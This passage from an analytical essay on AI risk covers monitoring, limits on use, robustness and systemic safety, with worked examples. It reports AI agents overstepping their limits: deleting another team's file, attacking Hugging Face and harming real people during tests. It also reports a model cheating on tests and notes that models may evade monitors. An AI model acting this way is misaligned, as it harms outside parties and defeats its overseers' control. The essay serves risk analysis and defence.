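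The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements". According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone. Even a better index of capability would be only half of a hazard assessment, since two models with the same score can have very different propensities. A cap could, however, limit how much damage a model can cause if its alignment fails.

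### Alignment and misuse

The claim that alignment lowers inherent hazards is convincing for the hazards Hendrycks and Mazeika have in mind, because a model less inclined to deceive people or seek power is less dangerous at any given level of ability. The claim is less convincing for the hazard that comes from ability itself.

Whether alignment makes a model less dangerous depends on what the model is aligned with. If alignment means doing what the user wants, better alignment makes the model more useful to a user with bad intent. In the 2021 agenda, alignment meant alignment with human values. A model with good values would refuse to help a poisoner if it recognised the intent, but a user can hide that intent by lying about the purpose of a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

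Gray Swan's separate misuse tests illustrate the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while single attempts to get its help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time, and those for biological weapons 2.9%. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 chemical-weapons attempts would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a successful attempt in a test need not provide enough help to build a weapon. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

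Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for this by putting malicious uses of AI under systemic safety and the detection of misuse under monitoring. But a dangerous ability is an inherent hazard by their definition, and none of the four areas covers removing it. Because research meant to improve safety can also make models more capable, they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

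One of their examples shows why removal is so difficult. Machine learning for drug discovery has also advanced the design of chemical weapons. In the experiment they cite, researchers used a system that proposed new drug molecules and penalized those it predicted to be toxic. With a small change, the researchers made it favor toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The system had used the same ability to predict toxicity to find safe drugs, so removing that ability would have made it worse at finding them.

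The company at Bhopal kept methyl isocyanate for convenience and could have done without most of it. A capable model is more like petrol, which people buy because it burns. Engineers can't make petrol non-flammable and still have a fuel, so they keep it away from sparks and limit who comes near it.

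## Exposure: monitoring a system or limiting where it is used

Keeping petrol away from sparks reduces the exposure term in the risk formula. An AI developer can reduce exposure to a capable model by watching the model and intervening when something goes wrong, or by limiting who can use it and what it can reach. Hendrycks and Mazeika assign exposure to monitoring research, although their example, a chemical plant built far from any town, reduces exposure by limiting contact.

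Hendrycks and colleagues say in the main text of the 2021 agenda that monitoring identifies hazards, and in the footnote about the wet floor that it reduces exposure to them. In one of their examples, a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building has a backdoor that lets in an intruder wearing a particular piece of jewellery. If the owner discovers the backdoor, retraining the system would remove the hazard. Encrypting the records inside would make the company less vulnerable to an intruder, and replacing the system with a guard would end the company's exposure to the backdoor. The discovery doesn't reduce the risk unless the owner acts on it, but it can help to lower any of the three factors, not only exposure.

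The timing of monitoring also matters. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The 2021 agenda's "monitoring" includes the first two. An audit can't interrupt a harmful act, but it can affect exposure by informing the developer's decision about whether to release the model, and to whom. It can also miss behaviour that appears only later. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this case when they warn that AI models might learn to evade their monitors.

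### What a warning has to achieve

A flood warning lets people leave before the water arrives, although it doesn't lower the water. This works only if the forecast is right and early enough, and people act on it.

In July 2021 a European forecasting system warned the German authorities of severe flooding in the Rhine basin several days ahead. But in the Ahr valley, the district did not tell people near the river to leave until late in the evening of 14 July, when the flood had already hit villages upstream. More than 130 people died in the valley. The authorities had identified the hazard, but many people were as exposed as they would have been without the forecast.

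Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar tests for automated warnings of cyberattacks. They would judge a warning system by its recall (the share of real attacks that trigger a warning), its precision (the share of warnings that are real), its lead time and the quality of its explanations. Operators need explanations because a warning of "unusual activity" could mean something harmless or the start of an attack.

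Lead time is harder to get with AI agents than with rivers, since an agent can delete a database in seconds. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger either automatic safeguards or a human review. An automatic safeguard can hold an action until the monitor has checked it, so the warning can't come too late, but every check slows the agent down. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend "loose coupling", which means connecting the parts of a system so that a failure in one doesn't spread quickly to the others, giving people more time to respond.

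A correct and timely warning can still fail because nobody heeds it. Hospital staff who hear hundreds of false alarms a day start to ignore alarms or respond slowly, a problem called alarm fatigue. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want detectors with high recall and few false alarms. Accurate confidence estimates also reduce exposure to a model's mistakes, because they help a doctor know when to overrule it.

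### Detection as a separate factor

Some engineering methods count detection separately. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways in which each component of a product can fail and what would follow. In its traditional form, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the scores:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

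A failure's scores of 9, 3 and 8 multiply to 216. If a better test lowers the detection score from 8 to 2, the product falls to 54, although the part fails just as often and does as much damage. The scores are rankings, so 216 doesn't mean four times as much expected harm as 54. But engineers can still use the scores to tell whether they have made a failure rarer or only easier to catch.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, separates two ideas that the AI version combines under "exposure". It rates a hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road. Controllability is how likely the driver, or someone else nearby, is to avoid the harm. Keeping a car off wet roads lowers exposure, while a warning light that gives the driver time to brake improves controllability.

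An analyst of AI systems can make the same separation inside the exposure factor:

Remaining exposure = share of use that continues × (1 − share of dangerous runs flagged × share of those stopped in time)

A limit on use changes the first term, and a monitor changes the part in brackets.

### Ways of limiting use

Engineers of automated driving systems define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe under those conditions may not be safe on city streets or in snow.

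*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf's version covers the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in each combination of these. In one example, a system for recognising skin cancer has learned from data that did not properly represent some groups of patients, so it may miss a cancer when used on a patient with non-white skin. A hospital could reduce the exposure by not using the system for such patients, but those patients would then lose any benefit it offers until the developer improved it.

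General-purpose models usually have no stated domain. Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to assess, because there are too many possible uses to consider, and recommends assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

Stating where a system may be used reduces exposure only if something keeps the system within those limits. A car can check its location and the weather, and keep its self-driving mode off when either is outside the limits. A language model often cannot tell whether a question about poisons comes from a toxicology student or a poisoner, so developers of such models tend to rely on limits that are easier to enforce, such as controls on accounts, tools and permissions.

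Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. In the Gray Swan test where an agent deleted a file that another team was using, limiting the agent to its own team's files would have prevented the deletion. AISI points out that an agent with more access can do more harm if it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions.

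Developers can also control how quickly a model spreads. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was concerned about misuse such as fake news. It published larger versions over the following months and the largest in November. A staged release lets a developer look for problems while few people have the strongest version, but some problems may take many users to find. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an image generator whose users eventually discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved the pictures. Users might discover a dangerous ability in the same way.

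In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. Anthropic said the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the company wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before similar abilities became common. The restriction reduced exposure to misuse, while the repairs were meant to reduce vulnerability and would still help after other people had similar models.

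Short of not using a model at all, the strictest limit is to use it only inside the company that made it. The table compares the options.

| Limit | What it restricts | Who or what remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions and purposes of use | People and property within the stated conditions, and others if nobody enforces them |
| Limited permissions | Files, tools and networks that an agent can reach | Whatever the task requires the agent to reach |
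| Staged release | Number of users, or strength of the model, at first | Early users and people they affect, then the wider public |
| Selected users | Who may use the model | Those users and anyone they could harm |
| Internal-only use | Use outside the developer | The developer's staff and computers, and anything its agents can reach online |

### A million agent runs

To compare monitoring with limits on use, suppose customers run an AI agent a million times and 100 of those runs are dangerous. A monitor flags 90 of the dangerous runs, and automatic safeguards or human reviewers stop 80% of those, or 72, in time. The other 28 dangerous runs go ahead.

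The monitor also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. There are 999,900 harmless runs, so this produces about 10,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alarms, or 0.9%, are real, so a reviewer would clear more than 100 false alarms for every real one.

If the developer instead cuts use to a tenth and the dangerous runs fall in proportion, 10 dangerous runs remain. With both measures, the monitor flags 9 of those 10 and reviewers stop about 7 of the 9, which leaves about 3.

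In the example so far, someone deals with every alarm. Suppose instead that reviewers have time for only 2,000 alarms and pick them at random. With the monitor alone, they would see about 18 of the 90 real alarms and stop about 14 dangerous runs. The last column of the table shows the results with this limit.

| Measure | False alarms | Dangerous runs that go ahead | The same, if reviewers can handle 2,000 alarms |
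|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor | about 10,000 | 28 | about 86 |
| Use cut to a tenth | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | about 1,000 | about 3 | about 3 |

A monitor helps much less when it raises more alarms than reviewers can check. Limiting the system's use also reduces the number of alarms, so the reviewers can keep up again.

A less sensitive monitor could also help if it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose it flags 70% of the dangerous runs and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces about 1,070 alarms. The reviewers can handle all of them and stop 56 dangerous runs, four times as many as the same staff stop with the monitor that flags 90%. A developer that reports only how many dangerous runs its monitor flags leaves out how many harmless runs it flags, which also affects how many dangerous runs the reviewers stop.

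Faster intervention can matter more than better detection. Even with enough reviewers, a perfect detector would leave 20 dangerous runs if people stopped only 80% of the runs it detected in time. The original detector would leave 10 if people stopped every dangerous run it detected in time.

The figure for limiting use depends on who loses access. Fewer than 10 dangerous runs may remain if the developer keeps the users it has checked most carefully, or many more than 10 if the people with harmful plans are also the most determined to keep their access. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous run doesn't create further exposure, for example by copying the agent to other computers.

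### Lost benefits and unknown hazards

Limiting use prevents far more ordinary work than monitoring does. Cutting a million runs to 100,000 prevents 90 dangerous runs and about 900,000 harmless ones, or about 10,000 harmless runs for each dangerous one. The original monitor interrupts about 140 harmless runs for each dangerous run that people stop, and most of those harmless runs can continue after a check.

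Whether the added safety is worth the loss of useful runs depends on how severe the harm would be. If a dangerous run deletes a file that can be restored from a backup, few companies would give up 10,000 useful runs to prevent it. If it could help to start an epidemic, even the 3 dangerous runs that remain with both measures would be too many, and the developer would have to reduce the hazard itself or stop using the model.

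Limiting use has the advantage that it can work against a hazard nobody has identified. Suppose the monitor looks for known kinds of misconduct, and half of the 100 dangerous runs are of kinds its designers did not think of. The monitor stops 36 of the 50 familiar runs and none of the others, so 64 go ahead. Cutting use to a tenth still leaves only 10 dangerous runs. Similarly, a chemical plant's distance from a town protects the residents even from a chemical that the owners do not know is toxic.

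Anomaly detectors are meant to detect unknown hazards, but in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual unless they had encountered it before. Malicious users also have a reason to try new methods, because developers can block familiar ones more easily.

Limits also miss some hazards, because people have to choose what to limit. A rule that keeps an agent away from bank accounts does not stop it from misleading its users. Only a general reduction in use lowers exposure to every kind of hazard, but it also sacrifices the most benefit.

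A monitor's performance can also change from one model to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, Korbak and many others, 2025) recommended watching the reasoning that models write out before they act, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports test results that AISI published in December 2026, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. If the monitor in the example flagged only half of the dangerous runs, 60 would go ahead instead of 28. This is a good reason not to widen a model's use based on a monitor's results with an earlier model.

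### Stolen and openly released models

Both measures depend on the developer controlling the model. While a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record what customers do, close accounts and change what the model is allowed to access. Someone with a copy can run it without the developer's monitor and ignore the rules on use. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore note that models unsuitable for wide distribution will have to run on secure computers.

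A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download deliberately gives up this control. It can set conditions in the licence, but it has no practical way to monitor private use or take the model back.

Other developers can undo a limit too, by releasing similar models. AISI found that the openly released models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this continues, a company that restricts a model because of its hacking ability may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one. The restriction does little lasting good unless software companies use that time to repair their products, as Anthropic intended with Claude Mythos Preview.

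### Exposure inside the developer

By late 2026 some people at the leading companies were considering limits much stricter than selected access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to the sources, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One idea was to offer outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics instead of the models themselves.

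Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It argued that its responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of the models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Two incidents support Anthropic's point. According to Mills, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. Neither incident required a public release, because the agents could reach outsiders over a network.

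AISI's response combined the two ways of reducing exposure. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, which temporarily ended the exposure from them. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. A testing institute exists to find out what dangerous models can do, so it can't avoid them and has to limit what they can reach.

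Limiting a model to internal use reduces some risks a great deal. An outsider planning a poisoning can't ask the model for help unless they steal a copy or have an accomplice inside the company. Restricting use does less to reduce the risk from a model that misbehaves without being instructed to. Such a model may have wider permissions inside the company than any customer would give it, because developers use their models to write code and run experiments.

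Some of that work affects later models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a parliamentary session in which the British prime minister read from a letter by AISI. In it, AISI said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If an internal model introduced a flaw into its successor, the public could be exposed to the flaw when the successor was released, even if the original never left the company.

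Outsiders also have less information about how a company uses a model internally. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired a parliamentary committee on science and technology, wrote to Britain's AI minister about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a limit on OpenAI's customers would not have protected it. Once the agents had escaped, the damage depended largely on Hugging Face's own defences.

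## Vulnerability: whom or what robustness protects

The sources apply "vulnerability" to people in some passages and to AI models in others. Robustness is the research area that lowers vulnerability in the risk formula, but robustness research on OpenAI's models would not have strengthened Hugging Face's defences.

In the everyday examples, the vulnerable party is a person, such as someone elderly on a wet floor or a plant worker without protective clothing. In the textbook, Hendrycks lists bone density and age among the things that make a fall worse, and notes that vaccination makes people less vulnerable to a virus.

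When the same writers discuss AI, they treat the model as the vulnerable party. In the wet-floor footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues mention the elderly in one sentence and in the next write that robustness makes "systems less vulnerable to hazards". The textbook likewise connects robustness research with "the vulnerability of AIs to adversarial attacks". A model is vulnerable in this sense if it fails on unusual or hostile inputs, such as a tilted stop sign.

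Some passages combine the two meanings. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems more robust, or depending on them less, to reduce "our vulnerability" to a system that games its objective. More robust systems make fewer errors, and an error does less harm to people who depend less on the system. Ferrigno and colleagues, who adapted the climate panel's version of the formula, refer to the vulnerability of "the system and its users".

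### From an unusual input to an injured patient

The two meanings belong to different parts of the same chain of events. An unusual or hostile input reaches a model, the model makes an error, the error reaches someone, and that person's circumstances affect how much harm it does. For a single kind of injury:

Expected injuries = unusual inputs × chance of an error on each × chance that the error reaches a person × chance that it injures them

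Robustness research lowers the chance of an error. Human vulnerability is the chance that an error injures the person it reaches.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to set doses of a blood-thinning drug. The clinic issues 10,000 prescriptions a year, and for 500 of them the laboratory reports a test result in an unfamiliar unit. A robust model recommends an overdose in 2% of those 500 cases, or 10, and makes no other errors. The clinic sends the doses straight to its patients, most of whom are frail and live alone. If 40% of the overdoses cause serious bleeding, four people are badly hurt.

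A second clinic has the same kind of patients but a fragile model, which recommends an overdose in 40% of the unusual cases, or 200. A pharmacist compares every recommendation with the patient's previous dose and stops all 200, so the model harms nobody.

| Arrangement | Overdoses recommended | Overdoses that reach patients | Serious bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model, no check, frail patients | 10 | 10 | 4 |
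| The same, with a blood test a few days later that cuts the chance of bleeding to 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust model, no check, younger patients (5% chance of bleeding) | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fragile model, no check, frail patients | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Fragile model, pharmacist stops every overdose | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers sometimes express reliability in "nines". A system that is right with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. The robust model, which is right on 99.9% of all prescriptions, therefore has three nines, and the fragile one, at 98%, has about 1.7. Hendrycks points out that this measure doesn't include how much damage an error does. A game-playing program and a self-driving car can both have three nines, even though the car's errors can do much more damage.

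Robustness still matters a great deal in this example, because without a pharmacist the fragile model injures 80 people and the robust one injures four. A pharmacist checking the fragile model would have to catch more than 95% of its overdoses to do better than the robust model does unchecked, since missing 5% would let 10 through and injure four people. People also tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so a pharmacist might miss a larger share of the robust model's errors.

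For the patient, the overdose is the hazard. A more robust model makes overdoses rarer, but a patient who receives one is just as likely to bleed. The follow-up blood test makes the patient less vulnerable.

The chain also applies to attacks. If someone tries to trick a language model into explaining how to poison a person, a robust model refuses, which protects people who may never have used the model.

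### The model as an element at risk

It is reasonable to call a model vulnerable. Hendrycks and Mazeika count systems, as well as people and property, among the elements that a hazard can affect. Structural engineers similarly assess how vulnerable a bridge is to earthquakes. They care about the bridge mainly because people cross it, but it makes sense to study the bridge itself because it is the part they can strengthen.

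An AI model can be in the same position within a hospital or a stock exchange. A developer can correct a model's weaknesses, unlike a patient's age, and one correction benefits every hospital that uses the model. Software can also fail too quickly for people to protect themselves. In the Flash Crash of 2010, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. More robust trading software could have protected investors.

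However, robustness has only a limited direct effect, according to the 2021 agenda. An appendix table shows which risks each research problem directly reduces. In the near term, robustness to rare events reduces risks to individual systems and the organisations that operate them, while robustness to adversaries reduces risks only to individual systems. Neither is marked as directly reducing risks to institutions and society. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to change as institutions came to depend more on machine learning.

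The mapping is misleading when an analyst takes a lower error rate as proof that people are less vulnerable. In the example of the two clinics, the most useful measures were a pharmacist and a blood test. An assessment of the model alone would leave out both, as well as the difference between frail and younger patients.

Some harm involves no failure of the model. A fraudster can ask a model for a polite letter about an unpaid bill and send it to thousands of pensioners. The request looks innocent, so even a robust model would write the letter. The losses depend on whether the pensioners recognise the fraud and whether their banks refund them.

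### Who is vulnerable, according to 272 experts

The largest recent survey on this question covered people and organisations. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, all of which 214 experts completed.

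The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, cyberattacks and a lack of capability or robustness in AI systems. For each risk they knew about, they rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The survey therefore covered who would suffer from a fragile model, whereas in the 2021 agenda the model itself was the thing in danger.

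AI users had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. So did "affected stakeholders", people who may not use a system but are subject to its decisions. Developers typically had ratings of 3 to 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations but are largely spared the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data were the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

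The sectors differed in which risks they were most vulnerable to.

| Sector | Vulnerability | Risks that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4–5 | Disinformation and influence; loss of privacy |
| National security | 4–5 | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | High | Fraud and scams; security flaws in AI systems; AI safety failures |
| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy; discrimination; overreliance and unsafe use |
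| Hospitality, agriculture and manufacturing, arts | 2–3 | Discriminatory outputs; job displacement |

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure, or how much an actor used or depended on AI, and sensitivity, or how much a hazard would harm that actor. Only sensitivity corresponds to vulnerability in the risk formula. Hotels may have low ratings only because they use little AI, so their ratings could rise as they adopted more of it, even if each failure did no more damage. An analyst who multiplied these ratings by a separate estimate of exposure would count exposure twice.

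The ratings are also opinions, unlike the recorded deaths behind the Disaster Risk Index. Some experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The experts agreed most about the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The finding that users and the public are highly vulnerable is therefore firmer than the middle of the ranking.

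The same experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to general-purpose developers and governance bodies, with median ratings of 4 to 5, compared with 2 to 3 for affected stakeholders. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine divide responsibility similarly, but that binding standards and liability in those fields give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else. Without such rules, a developer has more reason to fix errors that drive away customers than errors that hurt people who never chose its product.

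The experts surveyed also estimated how bad the harm might be. Assuming no new safeguards, their average estimates put the chance of a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, so these figures are a more reliable guide to how worried the panel was than to what will happen.

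The experts' written comments describe differences in vulnerability that a single rating for a whole sector leaves out. One expert considered a bank highly vulnerable to bias in its AI, but thought a person wrongly refused a loan was extremely vulnerable. Another described formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood sample. Some of them overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant.

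One such formula, introduced in the United States in 2009, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Patients who were not on dialysis could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate was 20 or lower. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 20.9 and could not start until the disease got worse. The formula was working as designed on ordinary inputs, so making it robust to unusual or hostile ones would not have helped. A more accurate test existed, but the expert pointed out that some patients' insurance might not cover it, which made those patients more vulnerable to the same error.

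### Withstanding harm and recovering from it

In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of such formulas. The correction helped people who were still on the list, but not those who had already died. It improved what risk analysts call the ability to cope, which some versions of the risk formula use as a divisor.

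Vulnerability affects how much damage a hazard does when it strikes, and ability to cope affects the recovery afterwards. In Hendrycks's wet-floor example, strong bones make a fracture less likely, while good medical care shortens the recovery. Robustness and resilience differ in the same way if robustness means withstanding a disturbance and resilience means recovering from it. Writers don't always distinguish the two terms. The 2021 agenda, for example, describes robustness research as creating models that are "resilient" to adversaries and unusual situations.

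Recovery matters most where many people depend on one service. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares a bank with a water company. If the bank's AI fails, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at the water company, customers may lose their water supply.

If such a failure stopped a town's pumps for 36 hours, a water tower holding a day's supply would cut the time without water to 12 hours, making the town less vulnerable. Even without a tower, operators who could restart the pumps by hand would cut it to two hours, improving the town's ability to cope.

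Making a model more robust can weaken that ability. Suppose the control system fails ten times a year and operators take two hours to restart the pumps each time, so the town goes without water for 20 hours a year. The developer then makes the system robust enough to fail only once a year, and the company dismisses its operators because they seem to have little to do. The next failure lasts 36 hours, almost twice the previous yearly total.

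Pendleton and colleagues warn of this kind of dependence. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need electricity and water. A power cut could therefore disable the AI that engineers need to restore power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They want it to become central to a broad set of measures, of which alignment is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's model robust against misuse won't stop an attacker who can use another, but a hospital with offline backups can recover whichever model the attacker used. They were announcing a new organisation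 that plans to study resilience, so they have an interest in calling it neglected, but their argument from widely available models doesn't depend on that claim.

Resilience is less useful against harm that nobody can undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that people's ability to cope might be zero if they lost control of a strong AI system. Backups and spare operators can't reverse an extinction. Against such risks, societies have to rely on preventing the harm or withstanding it, so robustness research matters more.

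Robustness research can directly affect how often a model fails on difficult inputs, and sometimes how well it recovers. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues propose models that keep adapting to new conditions after deployment. But robustness research can't provide a patient with insurance or a town with a water tower, or ensure that a water company keeps its operators, which is up to the company's managers.

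## Systemic hazards and safety as a property of the whole system

A water company that dismisses its pump operators creates a systemic hazard, a source of danger in the organisation or society around a technology. Hendrycks and Mazeika list many conditions that can make such hazards worse, including a small safety team, safety features that cost a lot to add, poorly informed leaders, a research field that doesn't reward safety work, and pressure from deadlines and competitors. Regulation and public pressure can make companies behave more safely, though often only after something has gone wrong.

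### Why systemic safety is not a factor in the formula

None of these conditions is a term in the risk formula, because each can change several terms at once. Suppose an AI company launches a model a month early to beat a rival. Its alignment team cuts training short, which leaves the model more hazardous. The company skips a staged release, so more people are exposed. Its customers have less time to prepare for a failure, which makes them more vulnerable. If risk is simply hazard times exposure times vulnerability, raising each factor by 20% raises the risk by 73%.

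The danger in systemic safety comes from a different source than in the other three areas. Adding a fourth factor for competition would count its effects twice, since they already appear as a more dangerous model, a wider release and less prepared customers.

Systemic causes are easy to miss because they are far removed from the accident. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes can be explained by faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system, but investigators for the US House of Representatives also found pressure to save time and money, and a regulator that had delegated much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. Replacing a faulty sensor would have fixed neither problem, and the faulty sensors don't explain why Boeing let the automatic system depend on one sensor at a time.

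### Tracing an accident to a failed part

Many safety methods assume that an accident is a chain of events that starts when something breaks. FMEA, which engineers also use to score failures, follows the chain forwards from each part's failure. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, defective bearings stop a hoist's motor, the hoist freezes, and a brake holds the load in place.

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, describes a delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. A fault tree would join those two conditions with an "and", because the danger requires both. It would join the alternative causes of going too fast, such as a bug in the speed controller or faulty brakes, with an "or". If each of those two faults occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, the robot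 goes too fast on about 2 trips in 1,000. If it also misses a pedestrian on 1 trip in 100, both conditions occur on about 2 trips in 100,000, provided the causes are independent.

A bow-tie diagram puts the accident in the middle, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. For a clinic that uses a model to set drug doses, the accident might be an overdose. A more robust model and a pharmacist's check would go on the left, and a follow-up blood test on the right. According to *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a set of textbook review questions, the measures on the left reduce the probability of an accident and those on the right reduce its severity.

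These methods work well when parts break in ways that engineers understand, but less well for large systems of people and machines. The review questions give three reasons. Parts can interact dangerously even when none has failed. Causes can run in loops, so there is no first event to find. Some conditions, such as haste, create so many ways for an accident to happen that blocking one of them achieves little.

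NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, probably crashed without any part failing. Investigators concluded that its landing legs most likely jolted when they unfolded, and that sensors in the legs registered the jolt as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as it was designed to do after landing, while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is based on systems theory, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. In STAMP, safety depends on "controllers" that keep a process within safe limits. A controller can be a thermostat, a nurse, a company's board or a regulator. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, for example because a part broke, a warning arrived late or someone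 acted on an outdated picture of the situation.

According to a 2026 essay on losing control of AI, which borrows the title of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, a controller must be able to sense, understand, decide and act. An AI company, for instance, senses what its agents are doing largely through logs, so false logs would impair that ability. A regulator might receive accurate reports but have too few staff to understand them.

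Leveson uses a tank of flammable gas to explain why reliable parts aren't enough for safety. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if the pressure keeps rising, the thicker tank bursts at a higher pressure and explodes more violently. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a tank with thinner walls safe.

Suppose a thin-walled tank bursts once in 100 years. A tank whose walls withstand three times the pressure bursts once in 200 years, but with roughly three times the energy. Over a long period, the more reliable tank releases about one and a half times as much energy in explosions. If the thin-walled tank instead had a relief valve that worked 99 times in 100, it would burst about once in 10,000 years. The owner would still have to pipe the released gas somewhere it could not catch fire, which also depends on the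 design of the whole plant.

Leveson (2011) concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Some engineers find this too strong. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, written by someone who has worked on reliability for over 30 years, accepts that a plant can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but maintains that the two are correlated. The gas tank example is compatible with this view, because thicker walls would make the tank safer if a burst did the same damage at any pressure.

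*Safety* applies the distinction to machine learning and treats robustness as a kind of reliability. A more robust model makes fewer mistakes, but people still have to plan for those that remain. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) finds that two well-known theories of how organisations handle danger also confuse reliability with safety. One theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. The other draws on organisations with few accidents, such as air traffic control, to identify habits that others could copy.

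### Taking the GPT-4o update through STPA

STPA is a method for finding hazards that Leveson and her colleagues built on STAMP. An analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws the system's control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and then works out how each could happen. The *STPA Handbook* describes uses in engineering, workplaces, organisations and computer security.

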